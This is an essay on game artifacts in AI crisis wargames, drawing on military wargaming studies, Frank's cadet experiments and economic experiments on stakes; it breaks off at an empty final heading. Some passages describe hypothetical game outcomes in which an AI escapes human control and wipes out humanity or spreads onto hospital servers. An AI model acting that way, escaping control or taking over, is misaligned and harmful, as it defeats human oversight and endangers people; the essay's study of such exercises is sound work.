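# Low stakes, playing to win and other game artifacts in simulated decisions

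## What a game artifact is and how AI crisis games are played

In a crisis game, people play leaders and decide what to do as an emergency unfolds. Armed forces have played such games for centuries. Since at least 2018, researchers have adapted them to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly as tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions or role-plays in which participants decide what their assigned actors do as a scenario develops. Some of what happens in any such game happens only because it is a game, and wargamers call this a game artifact. Artifacts are hard to tell apart from what would also happen in a real crisis, because both appear in the same notes.

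TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris that a reporter watched. Twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers played out a contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. Partway through, human-level systems came within reach, and no team spent anything on safety research that turn. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out the human race.

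The players were racing, which means speeding up AI development at the expense of safety to avoid falling behind a rival. If a real chief executive or president would have done the same, the session was an inexpensive way to see how a catastrophe could develop. Otherwise, it only recorded how twelve people behaved in a room in Paris, which is not a sound basis for policy.

### How a game runs

The organizers start by assigning roles. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game that the AI researcher Steven Adler played with about a dozen other people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its starting values. RAND, an American policy research institute, instead seats its players on a simulated Principals Committee, the senior group of the US National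 Security Council. A mock National Security Advisor leads the discussion, the members weigh options that their staffs have prepared, and the committee recommends a course to the president.

Play then proceeds in turns, each covering a period of simulated time. Adler's game came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Each turn in that game takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a full session takes three to four hours, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series typically have ten to 16 players and last two hours. At this pace, players may have five minutes to make a decision that would take a company's board weeks.

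The staff who run the game are called control, and they play every actor that no player holds. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how military games fail, lists control's jobs: translating what players want to do into the game's terms, blocking the physically impossible, working out results from models, rules and judgment, and telling players what happened. In the AI Futures game, one facilitator, called "Reality", does all this and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Control can also give players injects, which are pieces of news that move the scenario on, such as a leaked memo or a sudden blackout.

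Control has much more freedom in some games than in others. The *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes a role-play that has changed in this respect. In its earliest version, an expert simply narrated the result of each action. The designers later gave the actors fixed powers and resources and added a procedure for generating random events, which made sessions more consistent and easier to run.

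After the last turn, players hold a debriefing, or "hot wash" in military slang, where they explain their choices and learn what the others were doing. Red Horizon, for example, is a crisis exercise for up to 70 senior leaders in American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. In 2018 its American team came close to starting a nuclear war over an AI incident, and the other three teams learned of it only at the debriefing, according to the Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*.

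### Wrong tables and wrong choices

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, gave the standard definition of game artifacts in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006): "defects of simulation that corrupt a game's cause-and-effect relationships". People learn from a game by tracing what caused what, so if an artifact makes one of those links false, the lesson they draw from it is false too.

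Some artifacts are plain errors in the simulation. An umpire might look up the result of an engagement in the wrong weapons-effects table, which taints every decision a player bases on that result, though the player did nothing wrong. Or a software fault might display an enemy unit far from its true position, and the other side reacts to it. Rubel doesn't accept such errors as "fog of war", the ordinary confusion of battle, unless the designers deliberately built that kind of fault into the game. A player who guesses wrongly because his scouts saw nothing is different, since a real commander could make the same mistake for the same reason. The equivalent of a simulation error in an AI game would be a facilitator who misreads a rule and doubles one lab's research speed. A rival that launched a crash program in response would be reacting sensibly to a speedup that should never have happened.

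Other artifacts come from the players' own decisions, and Rubel thinks these are harder to detect and prevent. Wargaming rests on a tacit assumption that players make the best decisions they can. Those decisions may be wrong, but they must not be capricious or negligent. Boredom, resentment and ignorance of the subject all break the assumption. Rubel describes teams playing the enemy that turn cynical after the game's controllers forbid a reasonable move. They stop caring and make quite different choices from an engaged team.

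According to Rubel, even willing and competent players behave more aggressively in games than they would in life, for three reasons. No real lives are at stake. No subordinates protest when a player puts them in needless danger. And players need not plan for any "tomorrow" after the last move, because every game has a set end point or victory conditions.

All three apply fairly well to AI games. Nobody died when the team in Paris released its model. A real chief executive who overrides the safety staff has to face them the next morning, along with a board and lawyers, but in Adler's game a single player represented the whole safety community. The early CSER role-play typically had no tomorrow, because it ended when radically transformative AI appeared and the race was over.

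Still, Rubel is reporting a practitioner's impression, with no counts and no comparison with real commanders. His one example is that American players in Cold War games often lost their amphibious groups because they had left them in exposed positions, which looks at least as much like carelessness as aggression. The distinction matters in AI crisis games because a player who skips safety research may be gambling or may have forgotten about it in the rush to finish a turn.

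### The behavioral artifact

Rubel's aggressive player is an example of a behavioral artifact, a game artifact in the players' choices. A behavioral artifact is the difference between what a person does in the game and what the same person would do if they really held the same post. This difference is counterfactual because the person never faced the real decision.

The definition compares what the same person does in a game and in life, so errors caused by poor casting don't necessarily count as game artifacts. Weuve and colleagues remark that a junior naval lieutenant would probably be a bad choice to play the president in a large political game, because players who are out of their depth drift towards the level of detail they know. If such a lieutenant started an AI race out of inexperience, he would presumably start one in the real Oval Office too. The poor casting is reason enough to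 distrust the game's result, but his behavior isn't an artifact, because he would act the same way in both settings.

The gap between how people play and how they would act in a real crisis is almost impossible to observe directly. The crisis in the scenario has usually not happened, and if a similar one does, someone else will be in the post and the details will differ. Watching the play more closely does not help much. Players are likely to do things they would never do in reality, as Rubel concedes, but controllers rarely spot these moments, and it is almost impossible to work out afterwards when they occurred. Debriefing helps somewhat. Weuve and colleagues report one member's estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it at once. But a player who says they would really have made the same move is making another hypothetical choice, with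 as little at stake as the first.

A finding can recur across games and still be an artifact. Rubel describes an organization that gave a finding more weight the more often it turned up, and he objects that similar results can have quite different causes. In his invented example, a type of ship sinks in two games, once when the umpires were testing the ship and once when they sank it on purpose to see how officers would report the loss. The same caution applies to racing. If a feature of the format makes people race, it will do so in every session, so repeating the game won't improve the evidence.

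### As oneself, as the role, or to win

Another complication is that players understand their task differently. For example, a player might head an AI company whose rival is two months behind. Her safety team wants three more months of tests, but she releases the model now.

She may have chosen as herself, asking what she would do in that job with that information. Her move is then evidence of how a person of her experience and temperament handles the dilemma, which is very useful if people like her end up running such companies. The behavioral artifact applies most directly to this case, because the evidence depends on whether she would have dared to make the same move with a real model and a real public.

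She may instead have been trying to portray the assigned actor, choosing what she believes that actor would do. The Montréal announcement instructs participants to do this, acting "as that actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives". Her move is then a forecast based on her beliefs about AI executives, and its value depends on how well she knows them. If she is cautious and accurately portrays a reckless executive, she will act very differently from how she would act herself, and this difference is not an error. Players who have all read the same alarming articles can agree on a portrayal and all be wrong. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, want players who reliably represent the tastes and beliefs of the people whose roles they hold. Ideally, the players would be the decision makers themselves, for whom choosing as oneself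 and portraying the role are the same, but AI games seldom have such players.

Or she wanted to win, and had noticed that the first company to release a model does well. Anders Frank calls the extreme form of this "gamer mode", in which a player treats a wargame only as a game to be won and not as a picture of real events. Her move is then evidence about the rules. That evidence is useful only if the designers copied the real incentives correctly, in which case a player looking for a winning strategy may find the one that real companies will find. But designers also build their own assumptions into the rules. TIME reports that the rules of the Paris game reflect its makers' view that very powerful AI is coming soon and is highly likely to be dangerous.

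In each case, the notes record that the company released the model. Published accounts often draw conclusions about the real world from such records. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), on a game about AGI and relations between states, offers lessons about how nations might behave. That inference holds for players who portrayed governments well, but is much weaker for players who were trying to win. Most people probably mix the three approaches and may switch midway without noticing, so someone has to ask them for their reasons while they still remember.

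### The magic circle

The ideal player still remains at least partly aware of the game. Weuve and colleagues explain why with two ideas from the study of games. The magic circle, a phrase that goes back to the historian Johan Huizinga, is the place and time a game creates, where its rules give things a meaning they lack outside. The lusory attitude is the players' willingness to accept the limits of those rules for the sake of play. Weuve and colleagues compare it to the suspension of disbelief in a theater.

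A crisis game works only if players accept its fiction and stay engaged, at least to some degree. They may have to accept, for example, that the woman across the table is the president of China and that half an hour of play represents three months. Players who refuse, get bored or feel that their choices change nothing step out of their roles, cause trouble and tend to draw others in.

Too much devotion to a game's rules also causes problems. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who, while playing a computerized training game called NAVTAG, kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute to 30-second turns. He knew the switch meant that missiles were on the way, so he then turned the radars on and shot at them. He was thoroughly engaged and his tactic worked, but no ship could use it at sea because real combat has no turns.

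### Reckless or cautious

Rubel's three reasons all make players bolder, but Weuve and colleagues also describe games making players more cautious. Players often hold back when officials from their own service or agency are watching, or when they know who will read the report. An official playing a president in front of her superiors, for example, may act carefully to protect her career. Most professional military games promise not to attribute remarks to individuals for this reason. Weuve and colleagues also list players who will not go against the norms of their service or country.

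Low stakes can encourage restraint as well as recklessness, because players escape the real consequences of both. A player who halts a training run or signs a treaty to slow down gives up nothing, while a real chief executive who did so might lose investors, staff and the lead over competitors. "It was only a game" can therefore explain away a noble pause as readily as a reckless race. Which of the two it explains depends on who was watching, what the rules rewarded and how soon the game would end.

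## Swedish cadets who played a battle for points

A researcher can test the effect of scoring directly by changing what a game rewards and leaving everything else alone. Anders Frank, who wrote his doctoral thesis on educational wargaming, first recorded Swedish cadets fighting a computer battle and looked for moments when they stopped treating it as a battle. He later ran an experiment in which some teams played for points and others did not.

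### Three recorded sessions

Frank (2012), in *Gaming the Game*, observed 40 cadets learning ground warfare tactics with a ten-turn computer wargame. From 14 hours of recordings, he analyzed three sessions with 12 players in all. He was looking for gamer mode, in which a player pursues goals that are optimal for winning the game but suboptimal for what the game is supposed to teach. This definition is narrower than the usual complaint about competitive players, since a cadet who fights hard to win is in gamer mode only when good tactics and winning moves differ and the cadet chooses the winning move.

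In one exchange, a cadet proposed using the supply company as a wall for the artillery. A supply company's job is to bring up ammunition and fuel, but in a computer wargame it is also an object that can stand between the enemy and the guns. A real commander who used it this way would sacrifice the drivers who carry the shells, and the guns would soon run out. The cadet's idea makes sense if the battle ends in a few turns and no real soldiers die.

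The other exchange came from a pair who were losing. In turn 8 of 10, they began hunting for points. A real commander in their position would have to think about withdrawing, holding on until help came or saving what was left of the force, but these options matter little to someone collecting points before the game ends.

Gamer mode appeared intermittently in all three sessions and was most frequent in the final turns. This fits Rubel's remark that players need not plan for a tomorrow, but the recordings can't show that the approaching end caused it. By the last turns, players also know who is losing and have had time to learn how the game calculates its results.

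Frank also found that the cadets understood the wargame differently from how their instructors expected. The instructors had set a tactical problem, but some cadets spent part of the game solving a different one with the same units on the same map. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from a game's record.

Recording pairs has an advantage over the usual notes from a crisis game because two people who share a command have to agree on their next move. They give their reasons aloud, so nobody has to reconstruct them at the debriefing. Without the conversation, an observer would see only a supply company in an odd place and might attribute it to inexperience. Still, the study covers only 12 players, and a researcher had to judge which remarks counted as gamer mode, even though cadets joke and some proposals are not serious. Frank also did not compare these choices with the same cadets' choices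 on a real field exercise, so the recordings show that this way of thinking occurs but not how much it changes what people would do for real.

Players can treat a wargame as only a game because they are competitive, but also because unrealistic results lead them to reject the idea that it portrays warfare accurately. *Gaming the Game* concerns players who "game the game", while *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming* (2011) describes cadets in a war science course who played a commercial strategic wargame and saw the computer produce battle results they found unrealistic. The cadets responded in different ways, and some became keen to explain the strange result, which made the incident useful for teaching.

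In his doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode*, Frank (2015) traces the problem to the fact that a game is both a system of rules and a fiction, and players may attend to either or both at different times. That account predicts fairly well how players shifted in and out of gamer mode in the recordings. It also suggests that players could stop believing in an AI crisis game after a single ruling they find absurd, such as a treaty that China signs in five minutes. They may then keep playing energetically but no longer ask what a government would do.

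### The same battle without the points

The recordings could not show whether the points themselves changed how cadets played, since cadets might cut the same corners in any computer battle. To test this, Frank ran an experiment, published in 2014, in which he placed 81 cadets in teams and randomly assigned the teams to play with or without victory points. All the teams received identical orders, so their mission was the same on paper. Frank compared the health of their units at the end, over three rounds of play.

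Support units finished in worse health in all three rounds when teams played for points. In the first round, their average health was 1.21 with points and 1.62 without (p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if points had no effect. When Frank counted all units together, the difference was significant only in the third round, when average health was 1.06 with points and 1.42 without (p = 0.01).

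One would expect gamer mode to show in the losses of support units. Heavy losses among fighting units may simply mean that a team pressed its attack, but a supply company usually suffers because somebody put it in danger or didn't bother to move it away. Both the experiment and the cadet's proposal of a wall suggest that scoring was the cause, but the experiment is much better evidence because assignment was random.

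The statistical evidence is weak, though. Cadets played in teams, so there were far fewer matches than players, and a few unusual matches can change an average substantially. Frank also disqualified four matches in the first round, which had the clearest reported result for support units. If teams with points were more likely to be in a disqualified match, the remaining groups were no longer fully random.

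He also compared two groupings of units over three rounds, which gives six tests. If all six were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold would be about 26%. A strict correction divides 0.05 by six, which gives roughly 0.008, and neither 0.03 nor 0.01 is below that. The correction is probably too harsh, because the support units are also counted among all units, so the tests overlap. The consistent direction across the three rounds adds only a little support, because chance alone would put three independent rounds in the expected direction one time in eight.

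Unit health is also only a proxy for recklessness. A team may lose units because its opponent attacked harder, and a commander with an important objective may be right to accept heavy losses. Unit health also doesn't show whether the teams without points behaved as real commanders would, because they were playing a game too. They had no dead soldiers, no protesting subordinates and no consequences to face the next day. Frank estimated only the extra effect of adding a score to a game, which is one part of the behavioral artifact and perhaps not the largest.

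The players were also students, with little command experience to counter the attraction of a score. Officers with years of responsibility for real soldiers might have protected their support units in both versions. They might also have exploited the game more skillfully, like the naval officer who timed his radars to the computer's turns. Explicit points probably do make cadets more willing to risk units they should protect. It is still unknown whether points make people more reckless in general, and this experiment was too small to settle that.

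Nobody seems to have published a replication. The Swedish Defence University's *Research on wargaming and learning* describes continuing work with teachers and students, some of it meant to reduce the unwanted effects of gaming in education. But few researchers outside the profession have studied the subject. Sjöblom (2026), in *Missing in Action*, calls on game studies scholars, who have written a great deal about how entertainment games represent war, to study professional wargaming more.

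In *To Learn or not to Learn*, Alme and Hvidsten (2022) offer the clearest dissent, arguing that the supposed challenges of educational wargames are not a problem during play and may even be desirable. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they separate a mode of experience, which belongs in the game, from a mode of reflection, which belongs in the debrief. On this view, an instructor should let the cadets get carried away during the game and then make sure they switch to reflection when it ends.

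This is a sensible answer for a teacher, because a cadet who proposes a wall of supply trucks and then has to explain it to an instructor may learn more than one who never thought of it. It doesn't help a sponsor who wants the game to show what leaders would do in a crisis. Reflection afterwards can change what the players learn, but the move stays in the record, and someone who reads the report a year later may mistake it for a forecast.

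### Kinds of player

Weuve and colleagues borrow a list of five player types from a textbook by the game scholars Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Standard players accept the game's limits without having much at stake. Dedicated players do the same with more zeal and tolerate more complicated games. Unsportsmanlike players want to win so much that they break the unwritten rules of fair play, though they follow the written ones. Cheaters secretly break the written rules as well, and spoil-sports refuse to acknowledge the game at all.

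Outright cheating is rare in professional military games, according to Weuve and colleagues. The more common problem is that dedicated and unsportsmanlike players are surprisingly similar. Either may use what Salen and Zimmerman call a degenerative strategy, a way of playing that guarantees victory, usually by exploiting a flaw in the design. The designers may have known about the flaw and accepted it as a necessary simplification. So the players an organizer most wants, who read all the materials and take the rules seriously, may also be the ones who discover that a lab can skip safety research for three turns without penalty.

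A column by the military news site StrategyPage (2002) divides wargamers differently, into people who play to win, students of the historical situation, recreational players and "crackers". A cracker treats the game as a mathematical system and searches for weaknesses that will defeat any opponent. The column attributes some of the unusual results of Pentagon wargames to the mix of types on each team. It offers no data, but the suggestion is plausible. If one cracker among 12 players can change the course of a small game, two runs of the same scenario may differ because different people played.

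However, Frank's recordings suggest that these types aren't fixed. The same cadets went in and out of gamer mode within a single session, and Weuve and colleagues also allow that players can change type during a game. Screening out the most competitive people might reduce the problem, but a standard player who is losing in turn 8 can start playing for points too.

### When exploiting the rules is a finding

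Whether a move that exploits the rules is an artifact depends on what makes it work. The naval officer's radar trick depended entirely on the computer's turns. The supply company is harder to classify, because a real commander could put trucks in front of his guns, and they might delay an attacker for a while. But the game ends before the guns run out of shells, so it understates the harm of losing the trucks.

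An exploit that would also work in real life is a finding about the situation being simulated. For example, a game may reward players for releasing a model first, as real investors do. StrategyPage recommends having one or two crackers, players who look for exploits, test any new game so that the flaws they find can be fixed. The same testing would be useful in AI games, since any exploit that remains is more likely to come from the situation than from a mistake in the rules.

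People who watched the same exploit can still disagree about it, as they did over Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that involved more than 13,500 personnel. Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy, called Red. His attack, launched from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, defeated a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) wrote that he had no access to information from the American side, Blue, and struck first because Blue's ultimatums left him no other option. He objected to how the controllers responded. They ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship, and based that count on the minimum number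 of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and gave Red its orders. The controllers also refused to let him use nerve gas, and later scripted a Red surrender on two islands because Blue lacked the forces to take all four disputed islands.

General Kernan, whose command ran the event, gave the other side in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved the whole fleet there with them, although the Navy would normally fight from over the horizon. His staff had also switched off the ships' simulated defenses, which kept firing at civilian traffic. Blue could not wait for the gas to clear, as it would in a war, because transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and Van Riper "knew exactly when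 we were going to have to do certain things". If Red timed its threat to the aircraft schedule, it was repeating the radar trick, but if it meant to use gas against any invasion, as Van Riper maintained, a real enemy might well do the same. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but his command's own review acknowledged constraining free play to give Blue a win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The surprise itself looks like a finding, because Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experimentation, said that Blue's staff missed an attack he could see coming, but the number of ships sunk and Blue's eventual victory are both at least partly artifacts.

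### Games without a score

Crisis games about AI often have no victory points, and many professional designers would approve. Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* reports that Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organization CNA, told a 2023 panel that "winning is the wrong way to look at wargaming". Frank's experiment gives some reason to expect players to be less careless without points. But his teams without points still had orders and an opponent, and most people who face an opponent can work out what winning would mean.

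In a game about AI, players may each settle on different ideas of what counts as winning. One player on the American team may decide that she wins if the United States builds AGI first, and be tempted to skip the tests. A teammate may think they win if nobody dies, and be tempted to sign a treaty that no real president could get through the Senate. Either can be in a kind of gamer mode, since both have stopped asking what their government would do. Explicit points push all the players in the direction the designer chose, but standards that players invent can push them towards recklessness or caution, so an observer has to find out which standard each player adopted.

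The format probably influences that choice. If the facilitator announces every lab's research progress at the end of each turn, progress becomes the obvious thing to compare, and it may work as a score even if nobody calls it one. Safety work that isn't on the board is then much like the cadets' supply company, useful in the long run but something players can give up without any visible loss. No experiment has tested this on AI games, and a board that displayed deaths or public anger might well have the opposite effect.

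Like the losing pair from turn 8, a team that has fallen far behind in a simulated AI race may look for a goal it can still reach, such as sabotaging the leader or making the game end memorably. A real government in that position might also consider sabotage, for its own reasons. The move would look the same in the notes, and only what the players said to each other could show which kind of reason was behind it.

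Organizers could use both of Frank's methods. They could run the same AI scenario with and without a public display of research progress, assign groups to the two versions at random, and compare how much each team spends on safety. This would take many sessions, because a dozen players who react to one another count as closer to one observation than to 12. The other method takes much less effort. Two people could share each important role, as Frank's pairs shared a command, and organizers could record them as they argue about what to do.

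## Experiments that compare hypothetical choices with real ones

Frank's experiment varied the score, but neither group of cadets had anything real to lose. Economists have tested the effect of stakes more directly by offering people the same choice for imaginary money and for cash. The sums are tiny compared with the stakes in a war or an AI disaster. But one person can make both choices within an hour, so the experimenter can see how hypothetical choices differ from real ones, which crisis games don't show.

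### A lottery for imaginary money and for cash

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a menu of ten choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last. Participants then played the lottery they had picked in one of the ten choices, drawn at random.

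If p is the chance of the higher prize, the safe lottery pays an average of 2.00p + 1.60(1 − p) dollars, or 1.60 + 0.40p. The risky lottery pays an average of 3.85p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 3.75p. The two averages are equal when p is about 0.45. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, therefore takes the safe lottery four times and then switches. At p = 0.5, the safe lottery pays $1.80 on average and the risky one about $1.98, so anyone who still plays safe gives up about 18 cents on average to avoid the risk of winning only a dime. The number of safe choices is a simple measure of caution.

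Participants averaged 5.2 safe choices at these small stakes. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90, with the larger prizes sometimes hypothetical and sometimes paid in cash.

| Prizes multiplied by | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

At the highest stakes, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9 and the safe one paid $180 or $144. A person who chose the safe lottery when the chance of the higher prize was 70% gave up about $76 in expected winnings. Six of the 18 people at this level took the risky lottery only when the higher prize was certain. When the prizes were imaginary, raising them to the same size made almost no difference to people's choices.

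Of the 93 people who made the 20-fold choices with both hypothetical and real money, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and seven were bolder. A crisis game with a dozen players might therefore include several who treat risk much as they would in real life, but nobody could identify them from the notes.

A common model of risk may explain how people treat imaginary prizes. It values a sum x at x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r measures dislike of risk. Multiplying all the prizes by k multiplies the expected value of both lotteries by k^(1−r), so the same lottery stays better whatever k is. People playing for imaginary money behaved much as this model predicts, as though only the proportions between the prizes mattered, but people playing for cash did not. If players in crisis games also respond to proportions, raising a scenario's death toll from a thousand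 to a million may not make them much more careful.

These results also help in judging whether a player who skips safety research is gambling or just careless. Choices for imaginary money were slightly more erratic. Between 8% and 10% of them involved switching back to the safe lottery after taking the risky one, compared with about 5.5% at the two highest real stakes, and one person preferred a certain imaginary $40 to a certain imaginary $77. But according to Holt and Laury, the main difference was in how much risk people took, not in how many mistakes they made. Low stakes probably make players in a crisis game both bolder and more careless, and the lotteries give some reason to think that the effect on boldness is larger.

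In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended the use of imaginary stakes on the assumption that "people often know how they would behave in actual situations of choice". Organizers of crisis games rely on much the same assumption when they ask players at a debriefing whether they would really have made that move. Holt and Laury conclude that this assumption fails at high stakes because people typically underestimate how far they will go to avoid risk.

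Glenn Harrison and colleagues found a flaw in the design. Nearly everyone had made the small real choices first, then the large imaginary ones and finally the large real ones, so some of the extra caution could have come from practice or from the contrast with smaller sums. Holt and Laury accepted the point in a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), and gave 168 new participants only one menu each. When the prizes grew 20-fold, the average number of safe choices still rose from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money. With imaginary money it rose from 5.6 to 5.7, a difference that chance easily explains.

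At the original small prizes, it made little difference whether the money was real. A $5 bonus would therefore probably not make players take a crisis game seriously.

On balance, the lotteries support Rubel's claim that players are bolder because no lives are at stake. But the lotteries offered an obviously safe option, which an AI race often lacks, and participants could lose only a few dollars of earlier winnings. Releasing an untested model is a fairly clear gamble, and real stakes would probably make a chief executive less willing to take it. Starting a crash program to catch up with China is harder to classify. A president who thinks falling behind is the worst possible outcome may regard racing as the safe choice, and real stakes would then make him race harder.

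### Paying to punish

Low stakes could also make players more vengeful. A player who imposes ruinous sanctions on a rival after an insult does not have to live with the effects on her own economy. Economists study this kind of retaliation with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people regularly refuse low ones, giving up money to punish the proposer.

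Experimenters had long found that people kept refusing unfair offers in ultimatum games as the sums grew. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that the sums were still too small and that too few proposers had made very unfair offers. They wrote that many people might refuse 1% of ten dollars, but that it is hard to imagine many refusing 1% of ten million. They ran the game in Indian villages, where they could afford sums that were enormous by local standards, and designed it to encourage low offers.

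The blog outline *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that the stakes varied by a factor of 1,000, up to roughly a year's income. As the stakes rose, proposers offered more money but a smaller share of the total. Only one of 24 responders refused at the highest level, compared with more than a quarter at the next level down, where the sum was about a month's income.

So people became much less willing to punish unfairness when doing so cost them enough money. The estimate for the largest sums is imprecise, because one refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in five. The experiment compared small real sums with large ones and had no version with imaginary money, so applying it to a crisis game requires assuming that a game with nothing at stake resembles one with small stakes.

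That assumption seems reasonable for retaliation, but the result from the second-highest level suggests that not every angry move is an artifact. These villagers were willing to refuse part of a month's income to punish a stranger. Real leaders may also accept heavy losses to punish a rival, and they have a motive the villagers lacked, because retaliating today may deter an attack next year. If a simulated president answers a cyberattack with sanctions, low stakes are probably not the whole explanation. Low stakes would be a better explanation if he kept escalating long after the harm to his own country had become absurdly high.

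Experiments with imaginary sums suggest that people partly foresee how high stakes would change their behavior. In a 1995 experiment described in Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey of bargaining experiments with different stakes, Straub and Murnighan asked people for the smallest offer they would accept. The average was 20% of the total for sums between $10 and $100, which the experimenters might actually pay. It fell to 16.6% for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% for an imaginary million. The direction matches what happened in the Indian villages. But someone who gave the average answer for a million dollars was saying he would reject $100,000, and probably few people would do so if the money were real.

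Imaginary stakes have had less consistent effects on proposers. Forsythe and colleagues, in an experiment included in Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey, found that proposers were more generous when the money was imaginary. Gillis and Hettler later found that proposers offered less on average when the money was imaginary, but only after the first round. A one-hour simulated negotiation between the United States and China could therefore look more or less generous than a real one just because the stakes are imaginary.

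### Harming one mouse to spare five

The lotteries and ultimatum games suggest that players take too many risks and retaliate too readily. An experiment on moral choice suggests something different. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and let them choose whether to redirect it to one mouse in another cage. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know this. Other people answered the same dilemma as a hypothetical question.

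People were about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone, rather than act to reduce the total harm, when the dilemma was hypothetical as when live animals were in front of them. Their answers to a set of purely hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the live mice.

A crisis game can pose a similar dilemma. Suppose an AI system has escaped onto the servers of several hospitals, and shutting them down would kill some patients but probably save many more people elsewhere. A player may refuse because she doesn't want to be the person who killed patients, even in a story. If she really held the post, she might order the shutdown. Her restraint would then be a behavioral artifact that made the simulated government look too passive in responding to a loss of control. The analogy is loose, because the experiment involved mice rather than patients and some participants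 may have suspected a trick. Still, it is a reason not to assume that low stakes always make players more reckless.

### When money changes little

In many experiments, stakes don't matter much. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed studies that varied payment. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance, though it usually reduced the variation between people. It helped most in tasks where more effort produces better answers. But payment also tended to make people less generous and less risk-seeking.

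In a meta-analysis of many experiments, Barclay and his coauthors found that larger stakes had little or no effect in ultimatum games and slightly reduced giving in dictator games, where one person divides the money and the other has no say. These results are partly compatible with the ones from the Indian villages, because few experimenters can afford to offer anyone a year's income. If behavior changes mainly at extreme stakes, an average over ordinary experiments won't show most of the change.

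Karagözoğlu and Urhan also explain why stakes can matter for some decisions and not others. When more depends on the result, people may think harder and make fewer mistakes. They may dislike risk more as the sums grow, and they may give up on fairness or revenge when it becomes too expensive. A decision that involves no hard thinking, risk or sacrifice may be much the same in a game as in life. For example, a player who represents a safety institute and asks a lab for its test results is probably doing what a real official would do.

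### Careers and courts

Money is a poor substitute for what a leader personally risks in a crisis. Officials and executives often have to justify a decision to people who can end their careers. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on it.

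They found that accountability makes people more careful only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask and cares how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, while those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

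Real leaders face a mixture of these conditions. A president usually knows what his party wants to hear, which encourages conformity. He may also expect a hostile inquiry years later, from people whose views he can't predict. Once he has announced a policy, he has a strong reason to defend it even if new evidence suggests it was a mistake. A player who changes course after one bad turn may be more flexible than the president she portrays because she has made no promises to voters.

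Players also face no formal sanctions for their decisions, such as a lawsuit for releasing a dangerous model. In reality, voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach him. A board can dismiss a chief executive, shareholders and injured customers can sue the company, and prosecutors can bring charges if its managers lied to investors or regulators. An officer who refuses a lawful order risks a court-martial.

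Whether this absence makes players bolder depends on what the real person would have feared most. Courts mostly deal with harm that somebody can trace to a decision, so the threat of a lawsuit should discourage a careless release. Boards and voters may punish a leader for letting a rival get ahead, but a player doesn't face that pressure to race either.

A lawsuit can take years, and an executive who expects AI to transform the economy within 12 months may not worry much about a judgment in five years. Leaving out courts may therefore distort play less in the very fast scenarios that AI games tend to use than in a game about, say, a chemical spill. Leaving out the board probably matters more, because directors can fire someone within days.

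Organizers can restore some of these pressures. Control could play a company's general counsel, who warns in writing that the release may be unlawful, or a board that demands an explanation before the next turn. Lerner and Tetlock's review also suggests telling players at the start that they will have to explain their main decisions to an expert whose opinion they don't know. This would take almost no effort, but explaining a decision for ten minutes at a debriefing is much milder than testifying under oath.

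### The boss in the room

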